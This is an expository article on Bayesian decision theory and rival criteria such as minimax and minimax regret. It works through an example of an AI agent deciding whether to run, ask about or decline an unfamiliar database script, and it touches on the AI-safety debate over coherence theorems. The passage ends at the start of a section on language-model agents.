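# Bayesian decision theory and AI systems that act under uncertainty

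## The decision problem and three ways to choose

Bayesian decision theory is a branch of statistics and philosophy about how to choose an action before knowing the facts that determine its result. An agent that follows it lists the ways the world might be, gives each a probability, revises the probabilities as evidence arrives, and takes the action with the lowest average loss. Statisticians developed much of the theory in the mid-twentieth century for problems such as factory inspection and crop trials. An AI system that acts on someone's behalf faces a similar problem, since it may have to decide whether to execute a command without being sure what the command does.

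Other rules for the same problem don't use the average. One minimizes the largest possible loss, and another minimizes the largest shortfall from what the best action would have achieved. All of these rules start from the same few ingredients.

### The ingredients

A hypothesis is one complete description of how the environment might work. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) gives the example of an inspector who must accept or reject a batch of goods after testing only some of the items. Each possible proportion of defective items in the batch is a hypothesis. A hypothesis is also called a state of nature, a parameter, a model or a theory. The hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses to which the agent gives any probability.

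An action is anything the agent can choose to do, and the loss L(h, a) measures how bad the result of action a is if hypothesis h is true. In Wald's inspection problem, the loss from accepting the batch grows as the proportion of defective items rises above some threshold, and the loss from rejecting it grows as the proportion falls below that threshold. Economists usually work with utility and AI researchers with reward; a loss is the negative of either. Wald took the losses as given, though he conceded that some are hard to quantify, such as the loss from accepting a false scientific hypothesis. For those cases he suggested assigning a loss of 1 to a wrong decision and 0 to a correct one.

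Suppose an AI agent manages a company's database, and a user gives it a script that the agent did not write. The script is either safe or destructive, meaning that it would delete records the company needs. The agent can run the script, ask a human about it, or decline the task.

| Action | Loss if the script is safe | Loss if the script is destructive |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 0 | 100 |
| Ask | 3 | 12 |
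| Decline | 10 | 10 |

Losses are in arbitrary units. Asking about a safe script has a loss of 3, because it delays the work and takes the human's time. Asking about a destructive script has a loss of 12, because the human has to investigate and the work still doesn't get done. Declining leaves the work undone whether the script is safe or destructive.

An observation is a piece of evidence, such as the output of a security scan, whose probability may depend on which hypothesis is true. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history of observations. Wald called this a decision function. At each stage, his function either gives a final decision or specifies what to observe next, and the cost of observing counts towards the total. A trap is a situation from which no later action can recover the lost value. For example, running a destructive script leads into a trap if the company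 keeps no backups.

### Expected loss and Bayes' theorem

The prior P(h) is the probability that the agent gives to hypothesis h before taking observations into account. The expected loss of an action is the average of its losses, weighted by these probabilities:

expected loss of a = Σₕ P(h) L(h, a)

Let p be the probability that the script is destructive. Running it has an expected loss of 100p, asking has 3(1 − p) + 12p = 3 + 9p, and declining has 10 whatever p is. Running is best for p below 3/91 (about 3.3%), where 100p reaches 3 + 9p. Asking is best from there up to p = 7/9 (about 78%), where 3 + 9p reaches 10. Above that, declining is best. An action or policy is Bayes-optimal if it has the lowest expected loss under a stated prior or posterior. At p = 0.01 the three expected losses are 1, 3.09 and 10, so running the script is Bayes-optimal.

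Evidence changes p. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis once the agent has observed x:

P(h | x) = P(x | h) P(h) / P(x), where P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

Suppose the agent can first scan the script, at no cost, with a tool that raises an alarm for 90% of destructive scripts and 10% of safe ones. With p = 0.01, the probability of an alarm is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.108. After an alarm, the probability that the script is destructive is 0.009/0.108, or 1/12. This is only about 8%, because safe scripts are far more common and trigger most of the alarms, but it exceeds 3/91, so asking becomes the Bayes-optimal action. If the scan raises no alarm, p falls to about 0.1% and running the script remains best.

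The agent can also predict further observations. The posterior predictive probability of an event is the average of its probabilities under each hypothesis, weighted by the posterior probabilities of the hypotheses. If a second scan makes its errors independently of the first, the probability that it raises an alarm, given that the first did, is 1/12 × 0.9 + 11/12 × 0.1 = 1/6.

### The risk function and admissibility

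Averaging over hypotheses requires a prior. Wald wanted a way to compare policies without one, and his device was the risk function, which gives a policy's expected loss under each hypothesis separately. Leaving aside the cost of observation, for a policy π it is

R(h, π) = Σₓ P(x | h) L(h, π(x))

The average here runs over the observations that might turn up if h is true, and the result is a list of numbers, one for each hypothesis. For five of the policies open to an agent with the scanner, the list looks like this:

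| Policy | Risk if safe | Risk if destructive |
|---|---|---|
| Always run | 0 | 100 |
| Run if no alarm, ask if alarm | 0.3 | 20.8 |
| Always ask | 3 | 12 |
| Ask if no alarm, decline if alarm | 3.7 | 10.2 |
| Always decline | 10 | 10 |

Each step down the table lowers the risk under one hypothesis and raises it under the other. But an agent that asks when there is no alarm and runs the script when there is one has risks of 2.7 and 91.2, both higher than the corresponding risks in the second row. Such a policy is inadmissible. Formally, π is inadmissible if some other policy π′ has R(h, π′) ≤ R(h, π) for every h, with strict inequality for at least one h. A policy is admissible if no other policy beats it in this way. Wald's example was a statistician who must decide from nine noisy measurements of a quantity whether its true value is negative. Going by the sign of their median is inadmissible,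 because going by the sign of their average never has a higher risk and has a lower one whenever the true value is far enough from zero to matter.

Admissibility rules out some options but rarely leaves only one. Manski (2019) writes in *Econometrics for Decision Making* that there is no clearly best way to choose among the options that remain, and that each criterion turns the list of risks into a single number in its own way.

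With a prior, the natural score for a policy is its average risk, Σₕ P(h) R(h, π). At p = 0.01 the second policy in the table scores 0.99 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 20.8 = 0.505, about half the score of always running. It is also the policy that the agent reached above by updating p after the scan and then choosing. The two methods agree because a policy that minimises posterior expected loss after every possible observation also minimises average risk under the prior, as Evans (2026) proves in *Theory of Statistical Inference*. The agent can therefore wait for the evidence and choose an action only for the evidence it receives. Manski adds that the result holds when the set of available policies is unrestricted and some mathematical regularity conditions are met.

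The word "risk" can be confusing because it has other uses. Gutmann (2025), in *Probabilistic Modelling and Reasoning*, uses it for an action's expected loss under any distribution over hypotheses, including a prior or a posterior, whereas Wald's risk function involves no prior.

### Minimax and minimax regret

The minimax criterion, which Wald developed for cases where no prior exists or the experimenter does not know it, looks only at the worst entry in the list. The agent chooses the policy for which

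maxₕ R(h, π)

is smallest. Economists who measure welfare instead of loss call the same criterion maximin. In the script example without a scan, the largest losses are 100 for running, 12 for asking and 10 for declining, so a minimax agent declines. With the scan it still declines, whether or not there is an alarm. Under the destructive hypothesis every other action costs more than 10, and any policy that sometimes takes one of them has a risk above 10 there.

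Wald showed that, under weak conditions, a minimax policy is also Bayes-optimal for a least favourable prior, which is a prior that makes the lowest attainable expected loss as high as possible. In the example, any p of 7/9 or more is least favourable. Declining then has the lowest expected loss, which is 10.

Regret measures the loss suffered against the loss of the best choice for the hypothesis that is in fact true. Write B(h) for the lowest loss that any action has under h. Then

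regret of a under h = L(h, a) − B(h)

and the minimax-regret criterion picks the action whose largest regret over all hypotheses is smallest. For a policy, R(h, π) takes the place of L(h, a). If the script is safe, the best action is to run it, and the regrets are 0 for running, 3 for asking and 10 for declining. If it is destructive, the best action is to decline at a loss of 10, and the regrets are 90, 2 and 0. The largest regrets are therefore 90, 3 and 10, and a minimax-regret agent asks.

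All three criteria now disagree about the same script at p = 0.01:

| Action | Expected loss | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | **1** | 100 | 90 |
| Ask | 3.09 | 12 | **3** |
| Decline | 10 | **10** | 10 |

Only the Bayes-optimal action depends on p. Minimax always leads to declining and minimax regret always leads to asking, whatever the value of p, so the three rules do not all agree at any other value either.

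Minimax and minimax regret choose differently here because no action has zero loss when the script is destructive. Evans points out that if, for each hypothesis, some choice has zero loss, as Wald's correct decisions do, then regret equals loss and the two criteria coincide. They can differ when there is a hypothesis under which every action has a loss. Suppose the company had to pay a fee of 10 whenever the script was safe, whatever the agent did. The regrets would not change, and neither would the order of the expected losses, since every action's expected loss would rise by the same amount. But the largest losses would become 100, 13 and 20, and the minimax agent would switch from declining to asking.

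Both worst-case criteria can also favour randomising. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first edition 1954) gives the example of an even-money bet of one unit on an event. Betting has a regret of 1 if the event does not occur, and refusing has a regret of 1 if it does. Deciding by a fair coin reduces the expected regret to 1/2 in both cases, which is the lowest possible maximum. In the script example, running the script with probability 1/91 and asking otherwise lowers the largest regret only slightly, from 3 to about 2.97. An agent that minimises expected loss never gains from randomising, because an average of several actions' expected losses cannot be lower than the smallest of them.

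Differences in vocabulary confuse the history of these criteria. Savage discussed Wald's theory in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), and his later book credits Wald with the minimax theory. But the "loss" in that book is what most authors now call regret, so its "minimax rule" is minimax regret. Savage avoided the word "regret" because he found it too charged with emotion and because it suggests that the person eventually finds out how large the error was. The same book is also a founding text for expected loss. *On rereading Savage* (2021) recounts how the book's axioms for rational preference yield subjective probabilities and utilities together.

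### Known odds, unknown odds and unlisted possibilities

The evidence behind the figure p = 0.01 may differ greatly between companies. One company may have logged ten thousand scripts from the same source, of which a hundred proved destructive. Another may have received its first script from a new contractor and have no record to consult. The economist Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, reserved "risk" for measurable uncertainty and "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. Later writers call the second kind Knightian uncertainty, in which the agent has no grounds to assign a single probability.

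An agent in the second company has no log, but it can still write down a prior. Savage's view allows this because he treated probability as a person's degree of belief. Wald thought that in many statistical problems no prior exists or the experimenter does not know it. A middle course is to hold a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions with no weights assigned to them. The agent might include every p from 0.001 to 0.2. Running has the lowest expected loss at p = 0.001, but asking does at p = 0.2 (4.8 against 20 for running), so the set alone does not determine the action and the agent needs a further rule.

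A separate difficulty is that the truth may be a possibility nobody has listed. In Wald's theory, the hypothesis class is part of the statement of the problem, and the statistician knows that it contains the truth. Manski describes the list more modestly, as the states that the decision maker believes could occur, and that belief can be wrong. A hypothesis class is realizable if it contains the true environment and misspecified if it does not. For example, the script might delete nothing but copy customer records to a public address, which fits neither hypothesis in the table. Worst-case reasoning does not automatically protect against this, because the maximum, like the average, is taken only over the listed hypotheses. If the script is either safe or destructive as defined, the largest loss from declining is 10. If it is an urgent security fix, and the database stays open to attackers without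 it, the loss from declining could be far greater.

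## The case for minimising expected loss under a prior

Bayesians hold that a rational agent always minimises expected loss under some prior. In the most influential version of this view, the probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief, so two rational agents with the same evidence can assign different probabilities. Savage called supporters of this version "personalistic Bayesians" in a 1971 preface. They have defended it with a theorem about consistent preferences, an argument about bets, and a theorem that links Bayes-optimal policies to Wald's admissible policies.

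### Consistent preferences

Savage's theorem starts from choices and assumes no probabilities. *Subjective Expected Utility* (Denti, 2015) defines an act as a function that gives a consequence for every state. Running the script, for example, is an act that leads to a finished job if the script is safe and to lost records if it is destructive. Savage looked for conditions under which an agent's preferences among such acts, including imaginary ones, fit a probability and a utility.

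The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* counts six axioms for the case of finitely many consequences. Two of them do most of the work:

- Ordering. Preferences are complete, meaning that for any acts f and g the agent finds f at least as good as g, or g at least as good as f. They are also transitive: if f is at least as good as g, and g is at least as good as h, then f is at least as good as h.
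- The sure-thing axiom. When the agent compares two acts, it ignores the states in which they have the same consequence.

Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, point out that Savage himself used that name for an informal idea that motivated both the axiom above and another, under which the ranking of two consequences does not depend on the state in which they occur. The remaining axioms are more technical. One requires that the agent can divide the states finely enough to assign exact probabilities.

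If an agent's preferences satisfy all the axioms, there is exactly one probability P, and a utility U that is unique apart from its zero point and unit, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher value of

expected utility of f = Σₓ P(f leads to x) U(x)

Since loss is negative utility, this agent minimises expected loss. We can infer its probabilities from its choices between bets. Suppose one bet pays a prize if the script is destructive, and another pays the same prize if the agent draws a red ball from an urn of a thousand balls. If the agent is indifferent between the bets when ten of the balls are red, its probability that the script is destructive is 0.01.

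Both worst-case criteria break one of these axioms. Suppose we add a third hypothesis, that the server fails tonight, under which running, asking and declining all have the same loss. By the sure-thing axiom, the size of that loss should not affect the choice. But a minimax agent declines as before if that loss is 0, and is indifferent among the three actions if it is 100, because each action then has a largest loss of 100.

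Minimax regret conflicts with ordering. In the example with two hypotheses, suppose the agent has a fourth action, reporting the script to a security team, with a loss of 20 if the script is safe and 0 if it is destructive. The lowest available loss if the script is destructive then falls from 10 to 0, so the largest regrets become 100 for running, 12 for asking, 10 for declining and 20 for reporting. Adding the option to report makes the agent switch from asking to declining, even though it does not report the script, and no single ranking of the actions produces both choices.

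These conflicts count against the rival criteria only if a rational agent has to obey the axioms. The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that casts doubt on one of them, the sure-thing axiom. Savage's version uses a lottery with a hundred tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $500,000 on every ticket. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2.5 million on tickets 2 to 11, and $500,000 on the rest. The second choice is the same except that tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Many people take the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the chance of $2.5 million in the second. But the two options never differ on tickets 12 to 100, so under the axiom the payoff on those tickets should not affect the choice. Savage admitted that he had the same preferences at first, but he then reversed his second choice and concluded that he had corrected an error. Someone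 who still has those preferences after seeing the tickets laid out could just as well give up the axiom. Daniel Ellsberg later found a similar conflict in bets with unknown odds.

Another objection, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, is that the theorem's P and U need not match what the agent actually believes and wants, and that a different formula might fit the same choices. The reply given there is that expected utility is still the best explanation of those choices. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) makes a more modest claim for the method. He treats an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy that compares a decision to a gambler's problem in a pure game of chance. The analogy is good in some cases, but in others a different kind of argument is more convincing.

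### Bets that guarantee a loss

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. *On rereading Savage* traces the Dutch book argument to Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy in the 1920s. Suppose an agent has a degree of belief of 0.51 that the script is safe and 0.51 that it is destructive (the figures are from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*). If its degrees of belief set the prices it will pay, it pays 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the script is safe and another 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the script is destructive. It spends $1.02 and collects exactly $1. If the two degrees of belief were 0.49 each, a bookmaker could buy both tickets from the agent for 98 cents and collect $1. An agent avoids every Dutch book of this kind only if its degrees of belief obey the probability axioms.

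A version of the argument applies to learning. Take the agent with p = 0.01 and the scanner, for which the probability of an alarm is 0.108. By Bayes' theorem, the agent should raise its probability to 1/12 after an alarm, but suppose it plans to raise it to 1/4. Before the scan, it sells a bookmaker a ticket for $1 that pays $12 if the script is destructive, and the sale is cancelled if there is no alarm. It also buys a ticket from the bookmaker for 21.6 cents that pays $2 if there is an alarm. Both prices are fair by the agent's own probabilities. If the alarm sounds, the agent now values the $12 ticket at $3 and buys it back, losing $2. It wins $2 on the other ticket, so its net loss is the 21.6 cents it paid for that ticket. If there is no alarm, the first sale is cancelled and the agent again loses 21.6 cents.

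Real agents can decline to bet, and an AI system that manages a database may never be offered a bet. Defenders reply that acting under uncertainty is already a kind of bet, since running the script risks a loss of 100 to avoid the loss of 3 from asking. *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (Christensen, 2001) raises a deeper worry about both the Dutch book argument and Savage's theorem. Both connect beliefs to preferences, and it is not clear that preferences have any bearing on whether a belief is reasonable. The worry is less pressing for a designer who cares about the system's beliefs because of the actions they lead to.

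The Dutch book argument also supports only part of the Bayesian position. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, observes that Dutch books constrain an agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences. An agent could hold coherent probabilities about the script and still ignore them by choosing with minimax.

### Admissible policies and their priors

The complete class theorem, which goes back to Wald, connects admissibility, which is defined without a prior, to minimising expected loss under a prior. Suppose there are finitely many hypotheses, observations and actions, and the agent may choose between policies at random. Then a policy is admissible if and only if it is Bayes-optimal for some prior that gives every hypothesis a positive probability.

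With two hypotheses, the main idea of the proof can be drawn on a graph. Each policy is a point, with its risk if the script is safe on the horizontal axis and its risk if the script is destructive on the vertical axis. Randomising between two policies can give any point on the line segment between them. The attainable points therefore form a filled polygon, called the risk set, with lower risks towards the bottom left.

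If an admissible policy lies at point r, the region below and to the left of r contains no attainable point, because a policy there would beat the one at r. That region and the risk set are both convex and do not overlap, so a straight line through r separates them. The line cannot slope upwards, or it would cut through that region, so its equation is w₁x + w₂y = c with neither weight negative. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are a prior. A policy's average risk under that prior is w₁x + w₂y, and no policy has a lower average risk than the one at r. When r is a corner or lies on a sloping edge of the polygon, the line can be chosen so that both weights are positive.

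Conversely, if a policy is Bayes-optimal for a prior that gives every hypothesis a positive probability, no other policy can do at least as well under every hypothesis and better under at least one, because it would then have a lower average risk under that prior. The line used for two hypotheses becomes a plane for three and a hyperplane for more.

An agent with three actions and a scanner that either raises an alarm or does not has nine policies without randomising. Five of them are corners on the lower-left edge of the risk set, and each is Bayes-optimal for a range of priors:

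| Policy | Risk if safe | Risk if destructive | Bayes-optimal for p between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always run | 0 | 100 | 0 and 0.4% |
| Run if no alarm, ask if alarm | 0.3 | 20.8 | 0.4% and 23.5% |
| Always ask | 3 | 12 | 23.5% and 28% |
| Ask if no alarm, decline if alarm | 3.7 | 10.2 | 28% and 96.9% |
| Always decline | 10 | 10 | 96.9% and 100% |

A policy missing from the table shows why randomising matters. An agent that runs the script when there is no alarm and declines when there is one has risks of 1 and 19, and none of the other eight policies beats it. But following the second row with probability 3/4 and always asking with probability 1/4 lowers both risks, to 0.975 and 18.6, so by the theorem no prior makes the missing policy optimal. Declining after an alarm is optimal only if the prior p is at least 28%, and running the script after no alarm is optimal only if p is at most 23.5%,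 so a designer who wrote those two rules separately, each for sensible reasons, would have built a system that acts on two different priors.

The theorem does not determine which prior to use. Always running and always declining are both admissible, because for any p from 0 to 1 some row of the table is optimal. With infinitely many hypotheses, some admissible policies are Bayes-optimal only in a limiting sense, or for weights that do not add up to 1.

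### The dispute over coherence theorems

Some writers on AI safety draw a stronger conclusion from this mathematics, that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility. They argue that an agent that does not do so will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse for it in some respect and better in none, and that advanced AI systems will avoid such strategies. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes a large family of "coherence theorems" that point to the same core properties. In one of his examples, a traveller with circular preferences among cities keeps paying for taxi rides.

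Thornley examined the theorems that such writers cite and found none that supports the first step. Savage's theorem and the earlier one by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern for known probabilities start from axioms and do not involve dominated strategies. The complete class theorem concerns them, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley mainly argues against completeness. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none between the egg plus a dollar and the album. If they were indifferent between the egg and the album, they would prefer the egg plus a dollar. Thornley calls this lack of preference a preferential gap, and an agent with such gaps cannot be an expected-utility maximiser.

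The standard argument against gaps is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off. An agent that owns the egg and a dollar might swap them for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. It has lost a dollar, though neither trade went against its preferences. Thornley replies that nothing forced the agent to make both trades. It can follow the rule of never taking an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down, so it keeps the album after the first trade. He shows that this rule blocks every money pump for completeness. The rule also never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will face, and it can plan backwards from the last of them.

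Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that every theorem has assumptions and that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was odd. He gave a short proof that an agent with a price for every swap must avoid certain cycles if nobody can pump it for money, though he noted that his set-up assumes completeness. By the end, the two agreed on what the theorems contain and that a case for AI risk needs a separate argument that the system will have goals at all.

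John Wentworth and David Lorell gave a more substantive answer in *Why Not Subagents?*, arguing that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to fill them. In their example, two friends share a pizza and each can veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one ranks anchovy below both and the other ranks it above both. So the pair won't switch from mushroom to anchovy or from anchovy to pepperoni. If each gives up one veto with a suitably chosen probability, they get anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Both are better off by their original preferences, and together they behave more like a single utility maximiser. Wentworth and Lorell present this as a sketch. It assumes that the friends agree about which offers are likely, and that they plan ahead when they make the deal but not when they trade.

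Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, drops the second assumption. His agent compares whole plans and may pick any plan that no other available plan strictly beats. He proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. He also considers agents that do not know what choices they will face. The gaps in these agents' preferences do not close unless new options appear, and then the number of options that cannot be compared with one another limits how far the gaps close.

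Incomplete preferences create a different problem. Suppose an agent cannot compare apples with oranges and must choose between 10 of each for certain and a coin toss that yields either 22 apples or 22 oranges. The toss gives 11 of each on average, so an agent that ranks gambles by their average under every way of weighing the fruit prefers the toss. Yet it prefers neither 22 apples nor 22 oranges to 10 of each. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves more generally that when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options, the independence axiom, a close relative of the sure-thing axiom, conflicts with the principle that preferring one gamble to another requires preferring some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second.

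Thornley is right that none of the theorems he lists derives expected-utility maximisation from the avoidance of dominated strategies alone. How much this matters to a designer depends on where the losses come from. In the script example, completeness holds because the losses in the table are numbers, and any two numbers can be compared. The assumption is more doubtful when the numbers come from people. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the preference data behind current AI systems generally force people to pick one of two options and do not let them answer that the two are incomparable. A designer who drops completeness can still use probabilities. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) shows that without completeness, a standard set of axioms yields a set of expected utilities rather than a single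 one.

### Small worlds

Savage did not claim his theory applied everywhere. He contrasted two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". *Making decisions in large worlds*, by the economist Ken Binmore, explains that a small world is one in which you can always look before you leap, and that Savage thought it "ridiculous" and "preposterous" to treat every world as small. *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), an essay by Savage's son, quotes Savage's remark that nobody could plan a picnic or play a game of chess by always looking before leaping.

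The script example is a small world with nine policies. If the scanner gave ten separate yes-or-no readings, there would be 1,024 possible results and 3¹⁰²⁴ policies, a number with 489 digits. An agent that minimises expected loss can avoid much of this work by waiting for the result. But waiting doesn't supply a hypothesis that nobody thought of, such as a script that copies customer records to a public address, and the remaining calculation is still hard when there are many hypotheses and long sequences of actions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that exact maximisation is intractable, and that an agent with limited computing power may serve its own goals better by other means.

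One can reasonably apply the theory to a simplified version of a problem and use the result to check one's judgement, but the axioms provide no way to tell whether the simplification has left out something important.

### Where priors come from

Savage's axioms guarantee that a consistent agent has a prior, but they leave its content almost entirely free. The oldest way to choose a prior is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to alternatives when there is no reason to favour one of them. According to *On rereading Savage*, John Maynard Keynes still relied on it in his logical theory of probability of 1921. For the script, the principle gives 1/2 to safe and 1/2 to destructive, and without a scan the agent asks. But if someone lists four kinds of destructive script separately, each of the five hypotheses gets 1/5 and the total for destructive scripts rises to 4/5.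 The agent then declines, although only the list of hypotheses has changed.

Maximum entropy extends indifference to cases where the agent knows something. Among all the priors that fit the known facts, it selects the most evenly spread, meaning the one with the largest value of −Σₕ P(h) log P(h). Suppose a script can delete zero, one or two tables, and the only known fact is that the average is half a table per script. The maximum-entropy prior is then 61.6% for zero, 26.8% for one and 11.6% for two. With no known facts, maximum entropy gives equal probabilities, just as indifference does, so it also depends on how someone listed the possibilities.

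Another approach gives simpler hypotheses more weight, for example by halving a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. The prior then depends on the choice of description language.

A person can also test a prior against imagined data. In a 1959 discussion printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, a speaker suggests choosing a prior for a coin's bias by imagining up to a thousand tosses. The speaker rejects a uniform prior from 0 to 1 because coins are rarely far from fair, and prefers one confined to a narrow range around one half.

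Data reduce the influence of the prior but rarely remove it. Suppose each script from a source has the same unknown chance of being destructive, and the agent starts with a uniform prior over that chance. After s destructive scripts out of n, the agent's probability that the next one is destructive is (s + 1)/(n + 2). For the company with 100 destructive scripts in a log of 10,000, this is very close to 1%. For the company with a new contractor and no log, it is 1/2. Without a scanner, the agent asks about the contractor's first 29 scripts even if they all prove safe. After those 29, the probability is 1/31, just below the 3/91 at which running a script becomes the better choice. If the agent used the first company's 1% instead, it would run the contractor's first script without asking.

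Suppose one in five of the contractor's scripts is in fact destructive. Running the first one then has an expected loss of 20, and asking about it has an expected loss of 4.8. Yet both agents can satisfy Savage's axioms and avoid every Dutch book, and both choices are admissible. A designer can use these arguments to find conflicting decisions within a system, but needs evidence about the contractor's scripts to find out whether 1% is the right figure for this contractor.

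## How a Bayesian agent explores, asks and defers

An agent that keeps working with the same contractor can collect the evidence itself, because it learns something about the next script from each one it runs or asks about. Its choice about one script therefore affects both the loss on that script and how much it knows when another arrives.

### Learning while acting

The standard model of repeated action is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a loss L(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability T(s′ | s, a) that the action leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives later losses less weight. Write V(s) for the lowest expected total loss from state s onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

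V(s) = minₐ [ L(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The best action in each state attains the minimum. The agent must know T to solve this equation, but an agent with a new contractor doesn't know T. It has a posterior b over several hypotheses, each with its own transition probabilities Tₕ.

A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process deals with this by making b part of the state. Suppose the agent is in state s with posterior b and takes action a. The chance that it reaches s′ is the posterior predictive probability

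P(s′ | s, b, a) = Σₕ b(h) Tₕ(s′ | s, a)

and once it sees s′, Bayes' theorem gives its new posterior b′. The Bellman equation becomes

V(s, b) = minₐ [ L(s, b, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, b, a) V(s′, b′) ]

where L(s, b, a) is the loss averaged over b, and s′ includes everything the agent observes. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the same equation with rewards and a maximum. Nothing in the enlarged problem is unknown in the sense that T was, since the agent can calculate how likely it is to hold each posterior later on.

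Suppose the contractor will send two scripts, which are either both safe or both destructive, and the agent's probability that they are destructive is 0.8. If there were only one script, asking would have an expected loss of 3 + 9 × 0.8 = 10.2 and declining would have a loss of 10, so the agent would decline. With two scripts and no discounting, declining both has a loss of 20. If the agent asks about the first, the human's answer also shows whether the second is safe, and the agent then runs the second at no loss or declines it at a loss of 10. The expected total is 10.2 + 0.8 × 10 = 18.2. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore asks about the first script, which raises its expected loss on that script by 0.2 but lowers its expected loss on the second by 2.

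With the second script, asking beats declining at probabilities up to 17/19 (89%), rather than 7/9 (78%). The agent still runs the first script without asking when the probability is below 3/91, because running a script reveals what it does just as surely as asking about it.

Taking an action partly to learn from it is called exploration. Many learning algorithms need a separate rule to make them explore. Some follow a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty, for instance by adding a bonus to the estimated value of actions the agent has rarely tried. A Bayes-optimal agent needs no bonus, because V(s′, b′) already includes what the agent expects to gain from being better informed. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this an elegant solution to the trade-off between exploring and using what one already knows. How well it works depends on the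 prior, which determines how much the agent expects to learn.

It also takes a great deal of computation. In principle, the agent can work backwards from the last step, as *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) describes. But with three actions and two possible observations after each, each step can go six ways, which makes about 60 million histories after ten steps and more than 3 × 10¹⁵ after twenty. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the full problem is often intractable even in the simplest classes of environment, with very few exceptions.

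Searching only part of the tree can approximate the solution. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) describes a method that draws hypotheses from the posterior, simulates what would happen under each, and concentrates on the branches that look promising. With enough simulations, the result approaches the Bayes-optimal policy.

### Thompson sampling

A method that needs less computation dates from a 1933 paper by William Thompson. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true, and updates the posterior with the result. The probability that it takes a given action therefore equals the posterior probability that the action is best. While the agent is unsure, its draws vary, so it tries different actions, and it settles on one as evidence accumulates.

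The method works well in multi-armed bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of success, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. According to *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025), researchers have proved it near-optimal compared with other exploration strategies. In a Markov decision process, the agent can draw a complete set of transition probabilities and follow the best policy for that set before drawing again. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* implements this version with language models.

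Thompson sampling can perform badly when the useful action is to ask. In the script example, running is best if the script is safe and declining is best if it is destructive. Asking is not best under either hypothesis, so an agent that uses Thompson sampling never asks. At p = 0.1, it runs the script nine times out of ten and declines otherwise. Both actions have an expected loss of 10, whereas asking has an expected loss of 3.9. Asking is useful only when the agent does not know which hypothesis is true, but an agent using Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis and acts as if it were certain.

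### The value of a dry run

To decide whether a piece of evidence is worth gathering, an agent can compare its expected loss with and without the evidence. For a single script with p = 0.1, an agent with no further evidence asks, at an expected loss of 3.9. Suppose it can first run the script on a copy of the database, and that this dry run flags 90% of destructive scripts and 5% of safe ones.

| Result of the dry run | Probability of this result | Probability that the script is destructive | Best action | Expected loss |
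|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 0.135 | 66.7% | Ask | 9 |
| No flag | 0.865 | 1.2% | Run | 1.16 |

The average of the two expected losses, weighted by the probabilities of the results, is 2.215. The dry run therefore lowers the expected loss by 3.9 − 2.215 = 1.685, and the agent should do it if running it adds a loss smaller than that. A test that was never wrong would lower the expected loss to 1, since the agent would run every safe script and decline every destructive one. Perfect information is worth 2.9, and the dry run provides more than half of that value.

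Evidence that cannot change the action is worth nothing. At p = 0.001, a flag raises the probability that the script is destructive to only 1.8%, which is still below 3/91. The agent would run the script whatever the dry run found, so it should skip the dry run unless it is free. Free evidence never raises the agent's expected loss, as calculated from its own probabilities, because the agent can always ignore it.

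The agent can use the same calculation to decide when to stop testing. If the first dry run raises a flag, a second one with independent errors would lower the expected loss from 9 to about 7.9. An agent that considers one test at a time like this can miss cases where two tests are worth running together but neither is worth running alone, but it avoids searching the whole tree of possible tests.

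### Bayesian controllers for language-model agents

Many AI agents now consist of one or more language models connected to tools such as search engines and test runners. Some part of the agent has to decide which model or tool to call next, when to stop, and when to bring in a person. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this part should follow Bayesian decision theory even if the language models do not.

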